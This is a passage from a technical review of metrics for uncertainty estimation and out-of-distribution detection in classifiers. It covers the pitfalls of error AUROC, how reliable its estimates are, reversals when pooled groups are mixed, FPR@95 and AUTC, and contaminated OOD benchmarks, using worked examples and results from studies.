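If the answer with confidence 0.70 in the five-prediction example had been wrong, accuracy would have fallen from 60% to 40%, but the error AUROC would have risen from 0.83 to 1.0, because both remaining correct answers have higher confidence than any of the three errors.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, made the same change to the results of a real network. They trained a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, took the correct predictions with the lowest confidence among its 10,000 test results, and counted them as errors without changing their confidence:

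| Correct answers turned into errors | Accuracy | Error AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 |

The altered networks are no more accurate than the original at any confidence threshold, yet their AUROC keeps rising. The altered predictions had lowered the AUROC because they were correct but ranked below many of the errors in confidence. Changing them to errors raises it, because they rank below nearly all the remaining correct answers.

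Ding and colleagues conclude that comparing AUROCs is fair only when the classifier is the same. They recommend AURC instead, which also reflects accuracy. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) argues more generally that each classifier gets different inputs wrong, so each AUROC measures performance on a different detection problem. One model's errors may be easier to detect than another's, and the AUROCs alone do not show which model has the easier problem.

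Galil and colleagues disagree for three reasons. They consider the altered networks unrealistic, because a network that changed its prediction would almost certainly change its confidence too. They also argue that a network with an AUROC of 1.0 has better uncertainty estimates, since its user can accept every prediction above some confidence threshold without any risk. Finally, they found almost no relation between AUROC and accuracy in their 523 classifiers (rank correlation 0.03). The classifier with the highest AUROC was also the fourth most accurate.

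The low correlation is good evidence that AUROC does not generally favour inaccurate models, but it averages over very different designs. The correlation was 0.84 among 31 vision transformers and −0.68 among 28 networks of another transformer design, XCiT. Choosing among XCiT models by AUROC would therefore tend to favour less accurate ones.

The argument about risk-free answers is weaker. In the five-prediction example, a threshold of 0.85 accepts the same two correct answers before and after the change, so the user gains nothing from the rise in AUROC. The same is true of the altered DenseNets, because the original network has the same predictions above any threshold that excludes the altered ones. AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its errors, but that is not enough for choosing between classifiers.

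Error AUROC is best suited to comparing several confidence scores for one classifier, since all the scores are evaluated on the same errors. If the classifiers differ, the evaluator should also report their accuracy, and preferably their coverage at a required accuracy. Another option is to compare two classifiers only on inputs that both got right or both got wrong. The two AUROCs are then computed over the same pairs of inputs, but the comparison leaves out every input that only one classifier got right.

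The problem can also arise when a single model is evaluated on shifted data. If a corruption mainly turns low-confidence correct answers into errors, the model's AUROC can rise while its accuracy falls. A stable error AUROC under shift therefore does not prove that the model still performs well.

### Few errors make a noisy estimate

The error AUROC is an average over errors, so its precision depends mostly on how many errors the test set contains. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an approximate standard error from the AUROC, A, the number of errors, w, and the number of correct predictions, c:

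standard error² = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (c − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (w × c)

The formula assumes particular shapes for the two distributions of scores, so its results are only a guide. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026), a review that pools AUROCs from medical studies, uses this method when a study gives no confidence interval. For an AUROC of 0.90, the formula gives:

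| Test inputs | Errors | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.065 | ± 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.029 | ± 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.029 | ± 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.009 | ± 0.02 |

An AUROC estimate based on 50 errors is hardly more precise with 10,000 test inputs than with 1,000. Very accurate models are therefore the hardest to evaluate, and a difference of 0.02 in AUROC means little if there are only a few dozen errors.

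Bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty from the test results without assuming a shape for the distributions:

1. Draw predictions at random from the test results, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Keep each confidence together with its label of right or wrong.
2. Compute the error AUROC of the new sample. Skip the sample if it contains only correct predictions or only errors.
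3. Repeat this 1,000 times and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) follows this recipe within each group of patients. It compares each group with all the other patients using DeLong's method, a standard test for differences between AUROCs. Because it makes many comparisons, it applies a stricter significance level, which is equally sensible when testing many types of corruption.

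To compare two confidence scores for the same classifier, the evaluator should compute both AUROCs on each resample and find the interval for their difference, because the two scores often fail on the same inputs. If the test set contains several corrupted copies of each photograph, the evaluator should resample photographs together with all their copies, because the copies are not independent.

The bootstrap can fail badly on very small samples. Every usable resample of model B's results has an AUROC of 1.0, so the interval runs from 1.0 to 1.0. But suppose model B's true AUROC were 0.5 because half of its errors had higher confidence than all its correct answers and the other half had lower confidence. A sample with four errors would still have an AUROC of 1.0 about one time in sixteen.

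### Pooling several kinds of shift

Evaluators often combine results from several kinds of shift into one AUROC. The pooled figure then includes pairs whose correct prediction comes from one group and whose error comes from another. Kallus and Zhou write the result as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = Σ_g Σ_h (share of correct predictions from group g) × (share of errors from group h) × AUROC(g, h)

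Here AUROC(g, h) compares the correct predictions in group g with the errors in group h.

When AUROC is computed over several groups together, pairs from different groups can raise it above its value within any single group. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each of 100 clean images and classifies 90 correctly, then assigns 0.5 to each of 100 noisy images and classifies 40 correctly. Within each group the AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is tied. The pooled AUROC is 0.77, because most of the correct answers are on clean images and most of the errors are on noisy ones. The confidence separates clean images from noisy ones, but it can't help find the errors among the noisy images.

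The pooled AUROC can also change when only the mix of errors changes. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) gives an example from a set of mathematics problems, where a solution succeeds only if its format and answer are both right. A perfect format checker had an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting success. After further training, the language model nearly always used the right format. Most of the remaining failures were wrong answers, which a format checker can't detect, so the same checker's AUROC fell to 0.519.

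In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) ask whether one score can have a higher AUROC than another in every group and still have a lower AUROC on a mixture of the groups. They assume that only the proportions of the groups change, while each group stays the same internally.

They show that it can, using three groups in which half the predictions are correct. One score, which can be called the tiered score, depends strongly on the group. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, its values are:

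| Group | Score when wrong | Score when right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Within each group, every correct prediction has a higher score than every error, so the AUROC is 1.0. In an equal mixture of the three groups, a random correct prediction and a random error come from one of nine equally likely combinations of groups. The correct prediction has the higher score in the three combinations where both come from the same group and in the three where it comes from the higher-scoring group. It has the lower score in the other three, so the pooled AUROC is 6/9, or 0.667.

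In every group, the competing score gives each error a middle value, and gives each correct prediction a high value with probability 17/24 and a low value otherwise. Its AUROC is therefore 17/24, or 0.708, in every group and every mixture. The tiered score has a higher AUROC within each group (1.0 against 0.708) but a lower one on the equal mixture (0.667 against 0.708).

Testing the groups in pairs would not reveal the reversal. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the shares of the three groups, the tiered score's AUROC is

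½ + ½ × (q₁² + q₂² + q₃²)

With only two groups, this never falls below 0.75, which is still above 0.708. Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that, for any m, one score can be better on every mixture of up to m groups and still be worse on an equal mixture of more than m.

### Mixtures of image corruptions

To see whether such reversals occur in practice, Movahhedrad and colleagues tested one ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the 15 standard ImageNet-C corruptions at severities 1, 3 and 5. Its error rate ranged from 24.7% under mild brightness changes to 93.0% under severe impulse noise. They compared four confidence scores:

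- maximum softmax probability
- the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is higher when the probability is more evenly spread
- the difference between the two largest logits
- the energy score, which is calculated from all the logits together

Four scores make six pairs, so the three severities gave 18 comparisons. All the scores came from the same network and were used to detect the same errors, which avoids the objection by Ding and colleagues. Movahhedrad and colleagues used one set of photographs to find the better score in each comparison and a separate set to check the result. They certified a comparison if they could show that the same score was better on the second set for every possible mixture of corruptions.

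| Groups | Comparisons | Same winner in every group | Certified | Unresolved | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 corruption families | 18 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 corruption types | 18 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

The last three columns cover only the comparisons with the same winner in every group. When the corruptions were grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, a score that was better in all four groups was also better on every mixture of them. With the 15 types treated separately, there was one known reversal, between the logit difference and the energy score at severity 5. The score that was better on every type was worse by at least 0.05 on one mixture. The three unresolved cases may or may not be reversals, because an exact check was impractical with 15 groups and an approximate check was inconclusive.

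These results are reassuring for mixtures of broad families, but they cover one network and one set of corruptions. The certificates also apply only to the test photographs. An evaluator needs far more predictions to guarantee a result for new data. Movahhedrad and colleagues simulated the three-group example, in which the tiered score is worse by 0.042 on the equal mixture. Their method never confirmed the reversal with 2,000 predictions per group. It confirmed it in 32 of 500 simulations with 8,000 per group, and in all 500 with 32,000.

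### Mixtures of language tasks

Reversals were more common in a set of published results from the language model Stable LM 2 12B. The data contained 11,019 answers to multiple-choice tests, questions about a story, mathematics problems and trivia. 35 uncertainty methods scored each answer, giving 595 pairs of methods to compare. In the held-out half of the data, 239 pairs had the same method ahead within each of the four tasks. For 66 of these pairs, the order reversed on some mixture of the tasks.

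Differences in score scale between tasks caused the reversals. Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each score with its approximate rank among scores for the same task, using the other half of the data to determine the conversion. This left every within-task AUROC unchanged but removed all 66 reversals.

The reason is that once each method's scores have the same distribution in every task, the difference between two methods depends only on their differences within tasks:

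pooled difference = Σ_g q_g × e_g(1 − e_g) × (difference within task g) / [e(1 − e)]

q_g is the share of task g in the mixture, e_g is the error rate on that task and e is the overall error rate. The weights cannot be negative, so a method that is better within every task is also better on every mixture.

Aligning the ranks discards real differences in difficulty between groups. In the example with clean and noisy images, alignment would lower the pooled AUROC from 0.77 to 0.5, although the classifier was right to be less confident about the noisy ones. Alignment also requires identifying the group each input belongs to, and a camera may have no way to detect what kind of corruption affects its image.

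Alignment may not always remove a reversal, either. In a smaller test on another language model, Qwen3-1.7B, four pairs had the same winner in every task, but one of those winners lost on a mixture of tasks. Alignment reduced its losing margin only from 0.037 to 0.026. The 95% interval after alignment included zero, so this test does not settle whether the reversal remained.

Many of the reversals also depended on which answers counted as correct. Under the published labels, an answer about a story was wrong unless it matched the reference text exactly, including capital letters. A more lenient rule changed the labels of 676 of the 2,000 story answers. Movahhedrad and colleagues took 62 reversals they had found in the first half of the data and tested them on the second half, keeping the mixtures fixed. With the published labels, 55 still held, but only 13 held under all three definitions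 of correctness they tried. In the largest reversal they highlighted, one method was worse by 0.12 with the published labels but better by 0.22 or 0.31 with the alternatives.

An evaluator who pools several groups should therefore report their proportions, along with each group's AUROC and number of errors. The evaluator should also test mixtures of two groups, which were enough to find every reversal among the Stable LM results, although the three-group example shows that they can miss some. The pooled AUROC is relevant when a system applies one threshold to all its inputs, because it compares scores across groups. If each hospital or camera has its own threshold, the average of the within-group AUROCs is the better summary.

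## AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

The error AUROC covers only inputs from the model's own classes. To find out whether confidence drops on inputs from other classes, an evaluator can compute the OOD AUROC:

1. Take a familiar test set, such as the CIFAR-10 test images, and a foreign dataset that shares no classes with it, such as the house numbers in SVHN.
2. Run the classifier on both and record its confidence on every input.
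3. Label each input only by the dataset it came from.
4. Compute the AUROC as for errors, but pair every familiar input with every foreign one. The familiar input should have the higher confidence.

Each toy model has ten inputs from known classes and five OOD inputs, which gives 50 pairs:

| Model | Pairs in the right order | Ties | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 0.6 |
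| C | 50 | 0 | 1.0 |

Model C wins, although its confidence on the known classes is exactly backwards, because the metric ignores which of the known-class predictions were wrong.

Model B misranks 20 pairs because it gives its four errors a confidence of 0.85, below the 0.90 it gives the OOD inputs. If it gave those errors 0.95 instead, its OOD AUROC would rise to 1.0.

Any score can replace confidence in this procedure, and researchers call such a score an OOD detector. A common alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features (the values in the network's last internal layer) lie from the average features of the nearest class, adjusted for their usual spread.

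### The false-positive rate at 95%

Most papers also report the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, or FPR@95. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then measures the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. Lower is better, and random scores would give 95%.

With only ten known-class inputs, the toy models have to accept all ten to reach 95%. Model C then accepts no OOD inputs, while models A and B accept all of them. Model B does no better than model A here because accepting the inputs it misclassifies requires a threshold of 0.85, which is below the confidence of the OOD inputs.

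FPR@95 can differ widely between datasets with similar AUROCs. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) combined EVA02-L, a large image classifier, with 21 detectors and kept the best result for each OOD dataset. On one of the hardest datasets, the best AUROC was 83.3% and the best FPR@95 was 48.2%. On another, the best AUROC was slightly higher, at 84.2%, but the best FPR@95 was much worse, at 65.0%.

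For n OOD inputs and a fixed threshold, the standard error of FPR@95 is at most 1/(2√n). One of these datasets has 655 images, which gives a maximum standard error of just under two percentage points and a 95% margin of error below four points.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat familiar inputs as the positive class, others treat OOD inputs as positive, and a few do not specify which. If OOD inputs are positive, FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the system rejects when it detects 95% of OOD inputs. Model B's FPR@95 is 100% with familiar inputs as positive and 40% with OOD inputs as positive. The choice does not affect AUROC.

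### A threshold still has to be chosen

An OOD AUROC of 1.0 means that some threshold separates the two test sets perfectly, but users still have to find it. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) points out that the range of workable thresholds may be wide or negligibly small. For model C, the range is 0.20 to 0.32. If its OOD inputs had a confidence of 0.31, the AUROC would still be 1.0, but the range would shrink to 0.31 to 0.32, and a slight change in the data could make a threshold chosen from it useless.

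A deployed system also needs a single threshold for all kinds of foreign input, while benchmarks usually evaluate each foreign dataset separately. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared two detectors for CIFAR-10 classifiers, ODIN and SNGP, and set one threshold for each that rejected 5% of the familiar images. ODIN adjusts the softmax confidence with a temperature and a small change to the image. SNGP is a network that ends in a Gaussian process.

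| Foreign images | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: OOD images accepted | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% | 97.4% | 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 50.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |

A developer who had tested ODIN only on Tiny ImageNet would expect it to miss about one out-of-distribution image in 23, but at the same threshold it misses half of the images of house numbers.

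Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) to reward detectors that work over a wider range of thresholds. They plot two error rates as the threshold varies from 0 to 1: the share of familiar inputs rejected and the share of OOD inputs accepted. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves. A perfect detector scores 0 and an uninformative one 0.5.

When the score is confidence, the areas have a simple form. Averaged over all thresholds, the share of familiar inputs rejected equals 1 minus their mean confidence, and the share of OOD inputs accepted equals the mean OOD confidence. Therefore

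AUTC = ½ × (1 − mean confidence on familiar inputs + mean OOD confidence)

The toy models score 0.50 (A), 0.48 (B) and 0.43 (C) on this measure, so model C's perfect separation scores only slightly better than no separation.

AUTC depends only on the average score for familiar inputs and the average score for OOD inputs, so it changes with the temperature and ignores how much the two sets of scores overlap. Suppose one model gives every familiar input a score of 0.7 and every OOD input 0.5. A second model gives half its familiar inputs 1.0 and half 0.4, and half its OOD inputs 0.8 and half 0.2. Both models have an AUTC of 0.4, but the first has an AUROC of 1.0 and the second 0.75.

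Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC changes when the scores are rescaled, gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, and favours scores near 0 and 1 even where intermediate values would be better calibrated. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has a better (lower) AUTC than ODIN (0.26 against 0.34), although it accepted three times as many foreign images at the threshold in the table. They therefore recommend also reporting the error rates at a fixed threshold, which is chosen on familiar data or a separate OOD set and kept for every test.

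### The label records the source, not the error

The main objection to the OOD AUROC is that people usually want a detector to stop wrong predictions, and the metric does not check which predictions are wrong. Some papers also count shifted images as OOD, which adds to the mismatch:

| Input | Prediction | Accepting it counts as | For the user, accepting it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | right | success | right |
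| Familiar | wrong | success | a mistake |
| Shifted, counted as OOD | right | failure | right |
| Shifted, counted as OOD | wrong | failure | a mistake |
| New class | always wrong | failure | a mistake |

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports that a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 94% to 80% when they were brightened to one particular setting. If an evaluator labels the brightened photographs OOD, a perfect OOD detector will discard four correct predictions for every wrong one.

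They then measured how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They knew the source of every image, so they could simulate a detector that rejects all foreign images and accepts all familiar ones. They used two networks and 27 foreign datasets, nine of which contained new classes. In the new-class tests, every rejection was justified, but in the median test the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. With brightened, blurred or pixelated images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

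The share of wrong predictions that an OOD detector misses depends on how many OOD inputs the test set contains. On the toy data, a perfect detector would catch the five OOD inputs but miss the four errors on in-distribution inputs, which make up 44% of all wrong predictions.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors across all 54 combinations of network and dataset. The results differed depending on whether the goal was to find OOD images or wrong predictions. One detector clearly caught the most wrong predictions, but this did not show in the OOD results. Guérin and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test detectors on wrong predictions, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also aims to detect wrong predictions in its study of how to choose thresholds.

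### The joint benchmark of 2022

Jaeger and colleagues made the same objection in 2022 and based a benchmark, FD-Shifts, on it. At the time, separate groups of researchers worked on error detection, OOD detection, selective prediction and uncertainty estimation. All said they wanted to prevent silent failures, but each group had its own tests and rarely compared its methods with the others'.

FD-Shifts ran the same tests on methods from all four groups. The training data included wildlife photographs, tissue slides and the CIFAR collections. The test data covered familiar images, 15 types of corruption at five strengths, unseen subclasses of known classes, and new classes similar and dissimilar to the known ones. The main score was AURC, the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all thresholds, so a method could not improve its score by making its classifier less accurate.

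When testing detection of new classes, the benchmark leaves out familiar inputs that the classifier got wrong. The usual OOD protocol rewards a detector for accepting these inputs, but penalising it for accepting them would make the result less informative about new classes. In the toy example, removing the four errors raises model B's OOD AUROC from 0.6 to 1.0, the same as model C's.

Plain softmax confidence, or its average over several runs with dropout, came first or close to first on familiar data and on every shift except new classes. The AURC values for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 are typical (lower is better):

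| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Corrupted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| Unseen subclasses | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |

The distance score was better at detecting new classes, which researchers had developed it to do, but much worse at detecting unseen subclasses. Anyone who tested the scores only on new classes would have chosen the wrong one for most of the other failures.

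Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding puts softmax confidence at a disadvantage. Very confident networks produce many values so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1, which creates ties. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the error AUROC was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. Computing the softmax in 64-bit precision or raising the temperature first remedies the problem.

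These results are for methods from 2022. In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested only new classes and found that newer versions of the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest FPR@95 for six of eight classifiers.

### The best possible score

In theory, the best OOD detector does not depend on the classifier's task at all. Let p_in(x) be the probability density of an input x among familiar data, meaning how common such inputs are there, and p_out(x) its density among the foreign data. The best score is their ratio:

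best OOD score = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

*Falsehods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For any share of familiar inputs that a system may wrongly reject, rejecting the inputs with the highest ratio catches the most foreign ones. The ratio's ROC curve is therefore at least as high as any other at every point, so the ratio has the highest AUROC and the best FPR@95.

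Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the formula for the ideal OOD detector contains no class labels, predictions or measure of how serious an error is. If a developer relabelled every familiar image or replaced the classifier with a worse one, the set of wrong predictions would change, but the ideal detector would stay the same.

Computing the ratio requires knowing the distribution of the foreign inputs as well as that of the familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then exp(2x − 2), which always rises with x and achieves an AUROC of 0.92.

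A detector that uses only the density of the familiar data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.86. It makes avoidable mistakes by flagging inputs such as −3, which are rare among familiar data but thousands of times rarer among foreign data.

The ratio also changes with the foreign dataset. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that a network that learned perfectly to tell familiar from foreign examples would rank inputs exactly as the ratio does. But this ranking is best only for foreign inputs like those in training. Future inputs may come from anywhere, so no single detector can be best for all of them.

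### Do classifiers contain the right information?

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on ordinary classifiers do not measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Softmax confidence reflects how strongly the classifier favours one known class over the others, and the Mahalanobis distance reflects whether an input's features are unusual. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a dog if the aeroplane shares a feature that the network uses to distinguish dogs from cats.

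A model can have low confidence on an in-distribution image because the image is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, contain objects from several ImageNet classes. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images from new classes, the AUROC fell to about 0.6.

Classifiers can also assign high confidence to out-of-distribution inputs. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, detectors based on the logits had an average FPR@95 above 60%. They did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures, but that result may partly understate their performance because those pictures often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*).

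Li and colleagues estimated how much of the problem better feature-based detectors could solve. They trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, which a real detector cannot do. They attributed the oracle's remaining errors to information missing from the features. Even with the largest network they tested, the oracle's AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect on a hard set of new classes.

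Real detectors also performed worse than the oracle, mainly because most features were irrelevant to the comparison. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by over ten points on average. However, the combinations that helped with one out-of-distribution dataset made detection worse on others, as expected from the density ratio.

Several popular remedies ran into the same problem:

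- Training on foreign images with evenly spread labels improved the detection of most new classes but cost more than ten points of accuracy on shifted images of known classes.
- An added "none of these" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers, caught bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which looked more like the known class of porcupines.
- Methods based on uncertainty about the network's weights became worse at detection as the familiar training data grew, because more data leave less uncertainty about the weights.

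These experiments show that classifiers cannot be relied on to detect every foreign input, but their scores can still be useful. In the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best detector for EVA02-L reached an AUROC of 99.8% on photographs of unfamiliar plants. An indirect score can work very well when foreign inputs differ from familiar ones in ways the classifier has learned to detect, but it is difficult to know in advance whether they will.

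### A test with repeated human labels

In July 2026, Paplhám and colleagues tested whether good OOD detection indicates a good estimate of a model's avoidable error. Part of any classifier's error is unavoidable because some images are ambiguous. If 60% of people label a blurry photograph "cat" and 40% "dog", the ideal classifier outputs 0.6 and 0.4, and it still has some error. The avoidable error, or regret, is the model's expected loss minus that of the ideal classifier. With the logarithmic loss, the ideal classifier's expected loss on this photograph is 0.67. A model that assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.98, so its regret is 0.31.

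Ordinary datasets have one label per image, so they cannot show how much of the error was avoidable. CIFAR-10H provides about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Paplhám and colleagues treated the distribution of these labels as the truth and ranked fourteen uncertainty methods in several ways. Each method produced its own estimate of the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove, so the study did not directly test softmax confidence.

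| Ranking compared with the ranking by regret on CIFAR-10H | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| OOD detection, similar images (CIFAR-100) | 0.18 |
| OOD detection, dissimilar images | 0.04 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 |
| Regret again, with different random starting points | 0.93 |

The last row shows that the ranking by regret was stable, so instability in that ranking does not explain the low correlations. The two OOD rankings also agreed closely with each other (0.92), so OOD detection measured something consistent but largely unrelated to avoidable error on familiar images.

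With only fourteen methods, a correlation below about 0.54 could easily arise by chance, but the results do not rule out a moderate link either. On a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 for similar foreign images and 0.47 for dissimilar ones. With two other losses on CIFAR-10H, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.53.

The 0.96 for selective prediction also needs qualifying, because selective prediction ranks inputs by total error, and on CIFAR-10H that ranking was almost the same as the ranking by avoidable error. On one set of tree photographs, with networks trained on the full distribution of human labels, most of the error was unavoidable, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25.

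### Which foreign data?

The choice of out-of-distribution data can affect the result more than the choice of detector. The next table shows Rozumnyi and colleagues' results for EVA02-L, using the best of 21 detectors in each case. It also shows the results of a check by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who looked for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes in 400 random images from each older dataset.

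| Foreign dataset | Images containing a known class | Best AUROC | Best FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 98.8% | 5.8% |
| Places | 59.5% | 94.6% | 25.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 88.4% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD | 32.1% | 83.3% | 48.2% |
| NINCO | removed by hand | 96.7% | 16.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | removed by hand | 84.2% | 65.0% |

Testing only on the plants would make OOD detection look nearly solved. Classes similar to the training classes (near-OOD) are usually harder to detect than dissimilar ones (far-OOD), but a detector that handles the hard cases may still fail on easy ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues made simple artificial images of the kind a broken camera might produce, and many detectors that did well on natural photographs failed to reject them.

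More than half the images in Places and Species, which are used as out-of-distribution data for ImageNet classifiers, contain an ImageNet object, sometimes in the background. This can penalise the better classifier. In one photograph of a desert road, a vision transformer confidently recognised a pole, an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. An older network did not detect the pole and had low confidence, so the benchmark credited it with rejecting the image. For one strong detector on Species, over 85% of the supposed false positives contained an ImageNet class.

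Contamination also makes a high score harder to interpret. An ideal detector that treated every image with a known object as familiar would perfectly separate the 43% of Species images without one and do no better than chance on the other 57%, for an AUROC of 0.43 + 0.57/2 = 0.715. The best measured value was 0.884. If the inspected sample is representative, real detectors raised their scores by rejecting images that a classifier should accept.

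Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built NINCO, checking each of its 5,879 images individually. Another error is to label a class as out-of-distribution but leave its images in the data used to fit the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a case where this reversed the detector's scores, so that images labelled out-of-distribution were scored as in-distribution.

Out-of-distribution datasets often differ from the training data in lighting, framing or image quality as well as in content, and a detector may respond to these differences in appearance. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that recent detectors were better at flagging ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of known classes, than at flagging photographs of new classes. Softmax confidence seemed less prone to this bias.

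Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided the difference in style by finding out-of-distribution images inside ImageNet. Its validation set contains labelling mistakes, such as an aquarium fish labelled "electric ray". Human annotators examined 2,597 doubtful images and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. The best detector for any ordinary classifier accepted 64% of them as in-distribution at the 95% threshold.

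Models that match images to text did better when, for each known class, they also received about 20 names of similar out-of-distribution classes generated by a language model. The best FPR@95 was then 51%. It dropped to 6% when the list contained the true names of the out-of-distribution classes, so the model could already distinguish the images but needed the right class names to compare them with.

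**Tuning on the test's own foreign data.** Many detectors have settings that developers adjust with examples of foreign data. The usual safeguard is to tune on some images of a foreign dataset and test on others. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, show that this is not enough, because the detector can learn to recognise that particular dataset. They compared the usual procedure with one that keeps the whole test dataset out of the tuning and uses other foreign datasets instead:

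| What the developer fits | ImageNet: usual AUROC | ImageNet: dataset held out | CIFAR-100: usual AUROC | CIFAR-100: dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Weights for all the features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the most flexible fit appears to raise AUROC by almost 14 points but lowers it by six on an unseen dataset. This inflation was much greater when the inputs to the fit showed which known class an image resembled, because an out-of-distribution dataset tends to resemble particular classes. The number of fitted weights was not the main cause.

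Lee and Kang found no inflation when developers tuned a single constant on a separate validation dataset, which is common practice. For more flexible methods, *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) recommends that no foreign class appear in both tuning and testing. Holding out the whole dataset is stricter, because its classes may share a photographic style. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) uses simulated foreign data instead, since developers rarely have real examples of the foreign inputs their system will receive.

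### When refusing unfamiliar inputs is the goal

The OOD AUROC is appropriate when a system should reject unfamiliar inputs regardless of what the classifier predicts. For example, a program that classifies skin lesions has no correct answer for a photograph of healthy skin. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that, depending on the application, rejection can mean asking a person for help, moving a machine into a safe state or giving no answer. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on camera-based aircraft landing, reports that safety authorities such as the European aviation regulator EASA stress the need for this kind of monitoring.

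The objection about source labels is weaker here, because rejecting an input from a new class is never a mistake. In anomaly detection there may be no classifier, and users then want to know the source of the input itself. Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label for such cases.

A system can also use one score to reject foreign inputs and another to detect errors among the inputs it accepts. Model C's confidence would work well as the first score in such a system. An evaluator would test the first score with the OOD AUROC and the second with the error AUROC on familiar and shifted data.

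For the gate, the evaluator should report results for each foreign dataset separately, include both similar and dissimilar classes, and apply the same threshold to all the datasets. The evaluator should also consider the expected share of foreign inputs, because the OOD AUROC, like the error AUROC, does not reflect how common the inputs to be rejected are. Suppose a gate accepts 95% of familiar images and 17% of foreign ones, about what EVA02-L achieved on NINCO. If 100 of 10,000 images are foreign, the gate rejects 83 foreign images and 495 familiar ones, so only 14% of its rejections are foreign. If 1,000 are foreign, it rejects 830 foreign images and 450 familiar ones, and 65% of its rejections are foreign.

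## When the metrics rank models differently

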